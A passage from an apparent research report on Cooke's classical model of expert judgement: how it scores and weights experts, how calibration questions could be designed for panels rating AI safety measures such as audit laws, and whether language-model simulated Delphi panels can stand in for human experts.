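Expert A's 0.83 is the highest possible score on ten questions, because a perfect 1 would require half an answer in some bins. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, note that a perfect score takes at least 20 questions. They also warn against reading much into differences between good scores. In their example, two experts give identical estimates for ten questions, except that one gets four medians exactly right. A correct answer that equals the median is counted in the bin below it, so the more accurate expert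 scores 0.39 while the other scores 0.83.

### From accuracy to weight

An expert can score fairly well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges. The expert in the top row of the table, whose ranges never miss, scores 0.55. The model therefore also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.

To calculate it, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, if known, and extends it by 10 per cent at each end. (For a percentage, the analyst can simply use 0 to 100.) The expert's probability is spread evenly within each bin. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the interval that the four bins take up, the information score for the question is

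0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄),

and the analyst averages this over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, while one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. But width isn't all that counts. In an example from Hanea and Nane, someone who answers 15, 17 and 75 also scores about 1.15, because nearly half of the probability is packed between 15 and 17.

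An expert's weight is proportional to

accuracy × information,

or is zero if the accuracy falls below a cut-off. Say that expert A has an information score of 1 and expert B, whose ranges are narrower, has a score of 2. Before any cut-off, A's product is 0.83 × 1 = 0.83 and B's is 0.0018 × 2 = 0.0036, so A's share of the weight is

0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.0036) ≈ 99.6 per cent.

The analyst then pools the target answers by taking a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, which statisticians call a linear pool. Suppose the question is what percentage of serious AI incidents an outside audit would have flagged. Expert A answers 5, 20 and 50, which implies a 35 per cent chance that the true figure is above 30. Expert B answers 30, 35 and 40, which implies a 95 per cent chance. With equal weights the pooled chance is 65 per cent, and with performance weights it is

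0.996 × 35% + 0.004 × 95% ≈ 35%.

Cooke (2016) explains in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* that the cut-off ensures experts can maximise their expected score over many questions only by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine how high the cut-off should be, so the analyst tries several, scores each resulting pool on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of accuracy and information.

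### Why the result can rest on one or two people

Accuracy scores differ far more than information scores. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the best and worst experts in 33 panels and found that the best expert's accuracy score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. Information scores in an older set of studies ranged only from 0.25 to 3.81. Expert B would need an information score of about 460 to match expert A, so narrow ranges can't make up for missing the truth so often.

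Choosing the best cut-off concentrates the weight further. In 12 of the 33 studies, the highest-scoring pool was just the best expert's own answers. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated panels of eight experts and found that the optimised weights were equivalent to having 1.2 to 1.4 experts.

The model can give nearly all the weight to one expert, which may be reasonable if that expert is excellent, but it can also do this when the expert is only the best of a bad panel. In a study of political violence that Calleo reanalysed, all 15 experts who answered every question had accuracy scores below 0.001, yet one of them got 98.2 per cent of the weight. Hanea and Nane think an equal-weight pool is likely to be much better when everyone does so poorly.

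Which experts receive weight can also depend on a few calibration questions. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and seven of those eight received all the weight in some sets and none in others.

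Cooke's defenders reply that an expert with zero weight still contributes. Everyone's answers help to set the interval over which the probabilities are spread, and a zero-weight expert's knowledge may already be covered by someone else's answers. In an earlier ice-sheet study, only two experts had any weight, but removing another expert, whose weight was zero, lowered the pool's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3. This is a good reason to recruit a full panel, though most of its members would still have little influence on the final numbers.

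An advantage of the weights for a panel on AI safety is that they ignore job titles. A famous but overconfident lab researcher would lose influence to an unknown academic with realistic ranges. But the result could also depend on a single lab employee, and a good score wouldn't show that this person was impartial. Experts who distort their answers to calibration questions risk losing weight, but nobody may ever be able to check their answers about an audit law. Someone with valuable shares could answer every calibration question honestly, receive most of the weight, and then understate the law's benefits.

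### Do performance weights beat a simple average?

The 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed were professional projects carried out between 2006 and March 2015, on subjects from airport safety to invasive carp. Each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues later extended the collection to 49 studies with 530 experts. About three-quarters of those experts had accuracy scores below 0.05. Only about one in twenty would score that low if everyone's probabilities were right, so there is plenty of poor judgement for performance weights to remove.

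In 32 of the 33 studies, performance weights had a higher product of accuracy and information than equal weights. The test was in-sample, meaning the analysts scored the pool on the same questions they had used to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that such a test favours Cooke's method in two ways, because it reuses those questions and measures success with the method's own formula.

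Checking the pool against the target questions would be a fairer test, but the answers to those questions are usually unavailable, which is why analysts ask experts. Colson and Cooke instead used cross-validation, setting the weights with about 80 per cent of the calibration questions and scoring the pool on the rest. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose the eight that set the weights, and Colson and Cooke averaged the results over all 45.

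| Test | Studies in which performance weights did better | Typical ratio of their score to that of equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample, 33 studies | 32 | 3.36 |
| Cross-validation, 33 studies | 26 | 1.44 |
| Cross-validation, 49 studies | 42 | 1.63 |

Chance would produce 26 or more wins out of 33 only about one time in a thousand, so the advantage is probably real, although much smaller than the in-sample test suggests. It comes from narrower ranges, which gave the performance-weighted pools in the 33 studies about twice the information of the equal-weight pools but only three-quarters of the accuracy score. Cooke and colleagues consider this a small sacrifice, since average accuracy in the larger collection was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights, and perfectly accurate experts would average 0.5. But a study with ten calibration questions leaves only two for each test, which is very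 few for detecting overconfidence.

The ratio also varied widely between studies; it was about 7.5 in a study of errors by flight crews and 0.44 in one on surgical procedures. Performance weights tended to help most when the panel included at least one very accurate expert. In the larger collection, the typical ratio was 2.1 when the best expert's accuracy was above 0.5, and 1.2 when it wasn't. Colson and Cooke accept that an analyst might reasonably prefer equal weights when performance weights do better in-sample but worse under cross-validation.

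### Averaging probabilities or averaging limits

Part of the case for the classical model is about how it averages experts' judgements, separately from how it weights them. It uses a linear pool, which keeps the experts' disagreement, whereas the IDEA protocol's usual method of averaging their limits (quantile averaging) can hide it.

Colson and Cooke explain the difference in terms of density, which is how much probability an expert puts near a given value. Quantile averaging amounts to a harmonic mean of the experts' densities, and a harmonic mean stays close to the smallest number. The harmonic mean of 0.01 and 0.99 is about 0.02, while the ordinary average is 0.5. So one expert who thinks a value is very unlikely can almost cancel out another who thinks it quite likely.

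Quantile averaging scored below the 0.05 accuracy threshold in 18 of the 33 studies, while a linear pool with equal weights did so in one. An organiser who can't write good calibration questions can still avoid this overconfidence by averaging probabilities instead of quantiles, because equal weighting doesn't require calibration questions.

The same choice affects single best estimates. In one of the studies, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true figure was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of the equal-weight and performance-weight linear pools were both quite close to 200.

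Across 570 such questions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error of the equal-weight pool and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool. Cooke and colleagues call the second figure a 65 per cent reduction in error, but it works out as

1 − 1/1.65 ≈ 39 per cent.

The equal-weight pool's reduction is about 32 per cent, so most of the improvement came from averaging probabilities rather than weighting the experts. The comparison was also in-sample, which favours performance weights.

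### Objections and Cooke's replies

Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the model works on questions that the analyst hasn't used to set the weights. In 2008, as Colson and Cooke recount, he removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the pool on the missing question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least 9 times about 21 per cent of the time, so the result was inconclusive. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng later used the same approach. Performance weights did significantly better in their first analysis, of 28 studies, but not in their second, of 40.

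Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80 per cent chance of landing heads and another gives it 20 per cent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, a simple version of performance weighting gives them equal weight, and their pool says 50 per cent. But if the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favoured heads gets four times the other's weight, and the pool's probability of tails falls to

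(4/5) × 20% + (1/5) × 80% = 32%.

The analyst then tests the pool on the removed tail, just after shifting weight away from the expert who predicted it best. Holding out several questions doesn't entirely remove this bias, so the later cross-validation results may slightly understate the model's advantage. But the example also shows how much the weights can depend on a single answer.

Another possibility is that the high scorers were lucky. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the members of each panel, 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. Shuffling would make little difference if nobody was consistently better than anyone else. In 20 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of 95 per cent of the shuffled panels, whereas luck alone would produce only two or three such studies. They estimated that luck might be enough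 to explain the results in about a fifth of the panels.

The shuffling shows that some experts really are better at answering calibration questions, but it can't show that they are also better at the target questions, which matter most to someone choosing a safety measure. An expert could be well calibrated about recorded cyberattacks and badly overconfident about a law that nobody has tried.

More recently, Calleo has objected that the accuracy score assumes the calibration questions are independent. For example, ten questions might be about how well AI models will do on different tests this year. If one model turns out to be much better than anyone expected, all ten answers could land in everyone's top bin. This would count as ten failures, although the experts had missed only one thing.

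In Calleo's simulations with closely related questions, the model gave up to 68 per cent of well-calibrated experts a score below 0.05. The 18 to 21 questions in each of three real studies seemed to carry only as much information as 11 to 13 independent questions, although the estimates depended on how Calleo modelled the links between questions. Correcting for such links would raise many experts' scores. Across 45 published studies, 75 per cent of the experts scored below 0.05, but that share would fall to about 53 per cent if the questions had carried only half as much information as they appeared to.

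Cooke argues that users of the results should want independence, because experts who would widen their ranges after seeing a few misses weren't well calibrated to begin with. This is a reasonable answer for experts who are always too confident, but it doesn't help those whose misses came from one shared surprise.

The simulations also scored the weighting schemes on a different measure, which penalises each of the expert's three values by its distance from the truth. On new questions, performance weights without an optimised cut-off reduced the penalty by 16 to 19 per cent compared with equal weights. With an optimised cut-off, the results ranged from 6 per cent better to 1 per cent worse. Calleo deliberately made some of the simulated experts biased or overconfident, so real panels might gain less. Even so, spreading the weight among several good experts looks safer than searching for the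 best cut-off.

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who also co-wrote the review of Delphi experiments, criticised unequal weights in two articles in 2015. The title of the second says that only experimental evidence will determine whether such weights are useful. Hanea and Nane list them among the specialists who don't regard the model as appropriate. Cooke's general answer to critics is that anyone who accepts his principles (such as open methods and testing against data) but rejects the model should say which further principle it violates. Hanea and Nane know of nobody who has done so. Cooke's challenge may be fair to someone who rejects the model on principle, but it doesn't answer Bolger and Rowe's call for experiments. Hanea and Nane say the ultimate proof would be to show that the different weights lead to different decisions, which nobody has managed to do.

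Researchers at the University of Melbourne tried combining the model with IDEA. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) reused 58 people's predictions of 13 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, treating their best guesses as medians. Only 23 of the 58 had accuracy scores above 0.05. The typical group's product of accuracy and information was 0.41 with equal weights, and 0.50 or 0.60 with the two optimised kinds of performance weight. As in Cooke's collection, the gain came from narrower ranges, not better accuracy. Hemming and colleagues call the improvement modest and stress that it isn't guaranteed in other cases. The test was also in-sample, and performance weights nearly always beat equal weights in such tests.

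### Why the model can't score agree/disagree ratings

The classical model could not have been used to score the ratings in any of the three large surveys of AI safety measures. To score an answer, an analyst needs a true value and the expert's probability that the value lies in a certain range. A statement about what labs should do has no true value. An expert who somewhat agrees that audits would reduce the risk hasn't said how large the reduction would be or how likely it is.

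Hanea and Nane argue against using weights from one kind of task for another, saying there is no reason to believe that experts who do well at one will do well at the other. They point to two studies in which experts who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities were related. Weights from numerical test questions are even less suited to averaging experts' agree/disagree ratings of what labs ought to do, since those ratings also depend on values.

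The classical model doesn't easily handle the probability of a single event either, such as whether an audit will find a serious fault in a particular AI model. Cooke proposed a version for such questions, but it needs many more calibration questions and analysts have rarely used it. A panel would do better to ask for quantities, such as the percentage of incidents that audits would have flagged. The original advice was to use eight to ten calibration questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop that lasts a day or more.

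No published study seems to use the classical model to rate AI safety measures, although one could easily have gone unnoticed. The closest example may be *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019), which uses the model to weight cybersecurity experts. One calibration question was how many new types of ransomware had appeared over the previous year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also includes simple calibration exercises, but to prepare experts who aren't used to estimating probabilities.

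*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* comes closer to scoring experts, by checking whether those who were further from the group's view also expressed more uncertainty. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't measure calibration against the truth. An expert who is confident and right but disagrees with the group could look worse on this check than one who shares the group's mistake. Telling them apart would require questions with known answers.

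## What could raters of AGI safety measures be tested on?

Analysts can use performance weights only if they have questions with known answers. Nobody knows how much an audit law or a pause rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe, or is likely to find out soon. Analysts would therefore have to test the experts on something else and assume that the skill carries over.

Other fields have had to do the same. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study of what invasive species arriving by ship had cost people who use the North American Great Lakes. The researchers needed to estimate what fishing there would have been like in 2006 without those species, which nobody can observe. To test the nine experts, they also asked them to estimate 13 actual figures for 2006 that government agencies had not yet published, such as the size of the commercial catch. The experts' accuracy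 scores ranged from about a billionth to 0.45, and two of the nine received all the weight in the combined estimates.

This problem is harder for AI. The Great Lakes experts answered test questions about the same quantities as the target questions, with and without the invaders, but an AI panel has no comparable yearly figures on catastrophes to estimate. Colson and Cooke also pass on a warning that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. The effect of an audit law depends on how companies, auditors and regulators behave.

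### What makes a good calibration question

Raters could be tested on questions from their own field, but general-knowledge questions are unsuitable. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on questions such as the population of Venice, and that their scores on them don't predict how well they do in their own field. Expertise does make a difference on questions from the field. In an experiment described in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, teachers at a technical college did significantly better than their students on technical items.

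The experts also shouldn't know the exact answer, but they should be able to give a narrow range that contains it, as *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food to the Burden of Disease* recommends. Hanea and Nane prefer questions about future results in the panel's own field. Past results from that field, or future ones from a neighbouring field, are reasonable substitutes. Experts can look up past results, so if the panel works remotely, Hanea and Nane want a facilitator present while each expert answers.

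The test questions should have the same format as the target questions, usually a quantity such as a percentage. Small counts can produce impossible estimates. For example, if an expert's median for how many of five labs will adopt a practice is one, the only whole number left for the low value is zero. In the classical model, that would imply a one-in-20 chance that fewer than zero labs adopt the practice.

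The number of questions needed depends on what the analyst wants to learn. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), the classical model probably needs more than ten, though extra questions may eventually stop improving the result. In *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022) set the stricter standard of showing statistically that a particular expert is well calibrated. This takes more than 50 questions, but they consider 10 to 30 realistic. In one of their examples, the best expert's 90 per cent ranges contained the truth 14 times out of 16, and even that expert didn't meet the standard.

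To see the difficulty, suppose an analyst passes anyone whose 90 per cent ranges contain the true answer at least 80 per cent of the time.

| | Chance of passing with 10 questions | Chance of passing with 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated expert (ranges contain the truth 90% of the time) | 93% | 99% |
| Overconfident expert (70% of the time) | 38% | 8% |

Ten questions will usually catch someone who is hopeless, but they will often let through someone who is merely overconfident.

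Adding questions helps less when the questions are related. Calleo calculates that if the surprises on every pair of questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them gives at most as much information as about 15 independent questions.

### Forecasting a laboratory trial

The closest thing to a real test so far involved a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt three core tasks in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports the results.

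Before the results were in, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting contests), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of each group would complete all three tasks. The table gives the median predictions. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
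| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues redrew their samples at random many times, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75 per cent of the draws. This suggests that the order is real, but it could still be due to chance.

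The result was also noisy. The percentages correspond to 5 of 76 people and 4 of 77 in the AI group, so two more successes in that group would have raised its figure from 5.2 to 7.8 per cent.

It is also unclear whether the superforecasters were better at judging an *effect*, which is the skill that matters most for rating a safety measure. Their medians implied that AI would double the success rate, from 8 to 16 per cent, while the virologists' medians implied an increase of a third, from 30 to 40 per cent. In percentage points the two increases were similar, at 8 and 10, and in the trial AI made no detectable difference. The superforecasters clearly had a better idea of how hard the work is for a beginner, but to find out who best judged the effect of AI, an analyst would have to calculate and score each person's predicted difference.

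This trial led the same forecasters to revise their estimates of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Parry and colleagues also picked out the 15 people who had done best on 12 questions about the trial. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. Their median was lower than the full group's both times, falling from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

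The forecasters did think such trials were informative. If a later trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, their median forecast for an outbreak would rise to 0.7 per cent. Each repeat of the trial would also provide another calibration question. The forecasters expected 7 per cent of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated it in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030.

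This trial measured a danger, but adding a third group that used the same models with their safeguards switched on would have tested a safety measure directly. However, only one novice in 20 succeeded without safeguards, so safeguards could have prevented very few successes, and a trial of this size couldn't have detected the difference.

### Who has been right about AI so far?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Existing records are mostly about how fast AI improves.

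One of the longest comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. One of the four was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 per cent chance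 and experts 8.6 per cent.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. This was partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow trends. Tests of a panel on safety measures should also score these two rules, because if the trend rule does better than the experts, their weights don't mean much.

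The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The survey could supply calibration questions about companies, because one round, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, included questions on technology firms' hiring and value.

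Scores from 2026 also show that most forecasters underestimated AI progress. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they predicted would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months. The scenario *AI 2027* also overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on its numerical predictions was about 65 per cent of the forecast pace, and raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in July.

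So people close to the technology have forecast the speed of AI progress more accurately, which is a reason to listen to lab staff. But the leaders erred in the direction that appeals to investors, and forecasting speed is a different skill from judging whether an auditor would catch a dangerous fault.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes an error that involves something closer to that second skill. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity ability, was 20 percentage points too low. This seems to be partly because many forecasters expected labs to avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny. Raters of safety measures also constantly have to judge how companies will behave.

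### Four kinds of question

An organiser starting now could draw test questions from four sources. The questions below are examples, and the dates in the incident and audit questions assume that the authorities or auditors agree to release totals.

| Source | Sample question | Answer date |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished safety experiments | In a trial that researchers have finished but not published, by what percentage did adding an output filter reduce successful attacks on a chatbot? | 1 March 2027 |
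| Adoption by developers | Of the models that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft release in the first half of 2027, what percentage will come with a published report by an outside evaluator who tested the model before release? | 31 July 2027 |
| Incident reports | How many serious incidents will developers report to California under SB 53 in the first half of 2027? | 30 September 2027 |
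| Audit findings | Of the faults that auditors identify in the first year of audits under Illinois's SB 315, what percentage will developers have fixed within 90 days? | 30 June 2029 |

Unpublished experiments are the most promising of these. They come closest to the target questions because both concern the effect of a safeguard, and an organiser could collect a dozen within months. The organiser should choose the experiments before anyone knows the results. Otherwise, researchers might offer only the trials in which the safeguard worked, and the test would reward experts who always expect success. Such experiments also favour engineers over lawyers. When a panel covers several disciplines, Hanea and Nane recommend balancing the questions across them or using separate panels with their own questions.

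Questions about adoption would test whether an expert can predict what companies will do, which matters for judging feasibility. Anyone could check the answers in public documents. But an expert could correctly predict which labs will hire outside evaluators without knowing whether the evaluators make the models safer.

Incident counts track harm less closely than they seem to. The number of reports depends on how companies interpret the law and how many incidents they notice, so a good lawyer might forecast it better than a good safety researcher. One faulty model could also produce a burst of reports that makes everyone's forecast badly wrong. In the first years there is little past data, so even specialists may be unable to give a usefully narrow range. It would probably be better to ask raters to forecast proportions, such as the percentage of reported incidents that involved a model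 an outsider had tested.

Raters could be tested on audit findings, which are directly relevant to one of the most popular measures in the surveys. But the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, and companies will want to keep the details private. There are also only a few large developers, so a single bad audit could decide the answer. Auditors who already do voluntary work for labs could provide anonymised totals sooner, if their clients allowed it.

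### Would the skill carry over?

According to Hanea and Nane, one of the classical model's main assumptions is that experts' performance on the test questions predicts their performance on the target questions. They add that nobody yet knows how well experts can extend their knowledge even to neighbouring subjects. Raters tested on next year's filter experiment would have to extend theirs a long way to judge the effect of a law on catastrophes over 20 years.

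In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views of long-run risks were all close to zero. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters held similar views about the long run, so giving more weight to the accurate ones would have done little to settle the disagreement. This doesn't show that accurate short-run forecasters are no better at long-run questions, because nobody knows the long-run answers yet. The next set of answers, due in 2030, will at least show whether skill over two or three years predicts skill over eight.

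Judging an effect may also be a different skill from predicting an event. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems that were good at ordinary forecasts did significantly worse on conditional ones. People may not have the same weakness, but an organiser should test them on conditional questions before assuming they don't.

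One way to shorten the leap is to ask less ambitious target questions. In *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a study of obstetric fistula (an injury from childbirth), experts estimated quantities that could in principle be observed, such as the rate of long-term disability among a group of patients. A panel on audits could likewise estimate how many serious faults auditors find and how many of those the developer fixes. Good calibration questions exist for both. The inference from fewer faults to fewer catastrophes would still be untested, but readers could see exactly which judgements had been tested.

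### Experts who already know the answers

The best calibration questions are about unpublished facts, and lab staff know more of those than anyone else. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey that asked for forecasts of AI progress in 2025. OpenAI announced o3, a strong new model, while people were still submitting answers, and forecasts submitted after the announcement were generally more bullish. An OpenAI employee who already knew about o3 could have forecast more accurately before the announcement because of that inside knowledge, without having better judgement.

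That access would greatly raise a rater's score under the classical model. Someone who roughly knows ten answers can give very narrow ranges that always contain the true answer. If the true answers fell evenly on either side of the medians, those ranges would score 0.55 for accuracy, with an information score that no honest outsider could match. Inside knowledge might help with the target questions too, but the score would not measure how the insider handles real uncertainty.

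Some organisers exclude people who have seen the answers. For *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of an oyster parasite, two experts helped write the 15 calibration questions and so could not join the panel that answered them. Excluding every AI lab employee for the same reason would lose a lot of knowledge. A milder rule would excuse employees only from questions about their own company, including its adoption of safety measures, which they may be able to influence as well as know about.

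Excusing people from questions can inflate their accuracy scores. Suppose an outsider answers 20 questions and a lab employee answers ten, and 40 per cent of the true answers fall outside each person's 90 per cent ranges, half above and half below. If the rest split evenly around the medians, the employee's accuracy score is 0.10 and the outsider's is 0.006. They are equally overconfident, but the employee would get about 17 times the weight if their information scores were the same. Hanea and Nane describe the standard correction, which is to score everyone as if they had answered only as many questions as the person who answered the fewest. Both would then get 0.10, but the test would be less able to tell good experts from bad ones.

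Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, although labs are best placed to track some of the most important developments. For calibration questions, this suggests that labs should supply the results and an outside body should run the test. A lab could give that body the sealed results of 20 experiments, and the body would write the questions and hold the answers until everyone had replied. It would also need to know which employees had seen each result, so that it could excuse them from questions about that result.

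## Can language models stand in for the experts?

Testing experts adds time to a process that is already slow. A three-round Delphi typically takes three to four months, and specialists can charge several hundred dollars an hour. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* approached 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the risks in a single model of ransomware attacks, and nine accepted. By the time such a panel finishes, companies may have replaced the AI models it was judging.

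*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated that ransomware exercise with simulated experts. Each run took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. At that price, an organiser could rate audits again after every major release.

### How a simulated panel works

In Lorenz and Fritz's method, one language model plays all the experts and the mediator. The organiser writes the question, supplies the evidence and describes five expert roles, which for cyberattacks include a network defender, a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The model answers once in each role, giving an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons. The mediator then summarises the estimates and main arguments without attributing them. Each simulated expert reads the summary and keeps or revises its answer, and the organiser takes the mean or median of the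 final answers.

Lorenz and Fritz first tried the method on figures they could check, the scores of AI systems on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. They hid one system's score, showed the panel the others and had it estimate the missing one. With GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other scores would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

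That is a good result, but the questions were fairly easy. One simulated expert estimated GPT-4o's score at about 30 per cent because the model seemed weaker than one that had scored 38 and stronger than one that had scored 22.5. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and the tests, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three sets. An audit law has no similar measures with known scores to compare it with. The simulated experts also answered these questions in a single round, so the test can't show whether the feedback helps. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the set.

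### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the pilot study in which two groups of human experts had disagreed about how much AI would help criminals write malicious software. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one group's by 5 points on average. But the two human groups were about 17 points apart, so the model could not have closely matched both.

In the ransomware exercise, the simulated panels' estimates were close to the human experts' for probabilities, but not always for open-ended quantities. The table gives the median answers for the most capable AI the experts considered.

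| | Starting figure, without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

The original ransomware study had run its own simulated panel with another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Again, the probabilities were close to the human ones, within 6 per cent on average, but the quantities were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent. The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the humans did, and their estimates of total risk were much lower. The other Claude model had put the number of attackers at almost six times the human figure. The two panels had different instructions as well as different models, but an organiser who had run only one of them would not have seen that the quantities could fall well above or well below the human figures.

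The size of the ransom caused a more instructive disagreement. The briefing said that 30 per cent of victims pay, and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000, as the organisers had intended. In both of Lorenz and Fritz's panels, four of the five simulated experts started instead from the average over all victims:

30% × $550,000 = $165,000.

The fifth member of the Opus panel had used the intended figure and estimated $575,000. After reading the mediator's summary, it cut its estimate to $275,000, saying it had been an outlier. Human Delphi panellists sometimes do the same, but reputation and fatigue can't explain the change here. The fifth member of the GPT panel kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

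Once Lorenz and Fritz had reworded the question, every first-round estimate for the least capable AI was within 6 per cent of $550,000. The misreading makes an estimate 70 per cent too low, so it might also explain some of the low figures in the original study. A simulated panel may be most useful for finding such ambiguities before busy experts see the questions, which doesn't require trusting the panel's numbers.

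A simulated panel can also take account of new evidence quickly. Lorenz and Fritz repeated an expert study of melting ice sheets with two simulated panels. Both put sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming at about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts. Lorenz and Fritz then added observations made since the expert study, and the GPT-5.1 panel's median forecasts of sea-level rise fell by 11 to 28 per cent. The drop shows that the panel responds to evidence, but not that it responds by the right amount.

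### Letting the model read and people judge

A more cautious design keeps the human panel and uses the model for background reading. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise the literature for panels of six senior experts. A human facilitator chose the permitted sources, checked the material and decided how to classify disagreements. Gemini also answered the questions itself, for comparison with the panel.

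Speed and Metwally report that Gemini reproduced 95 per cent of the conclusions of six published expert statements, on subjects such as concussion and high blood pressure. They told it to use only evidence that was public when the experts met, but Gemini may already have learned the published conclusions in training, and an instruction can't remove them. A fairer comparison used a new panel of six clinicians, who rated 20 statements about insomnia. Gemini's answers agreed in direction with theirs on 19 of the 20.

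Gemini's reasons lacked the practical experience in the clinicians' answers. In a later study of strength training, it differed from the experts on four of 159 items, all four of which called for judgement about a particular context. This gap would probably be wider for AI safety measures, because much of the useful knowledge is about what happens inside labs and is unpublished. A model simulating a lab employee can repeat what lab staff have said in public, but it has no information about how managers reacted to the last audit.

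One risk specific to the hybrid is that if everyone on the panel starts from the same summary, they all miss whatever it leaves out. To check for this, an organiser could have half the panel answer before reading the summary and compare their answers with the other half's.

### AI forecasters and what their records cover

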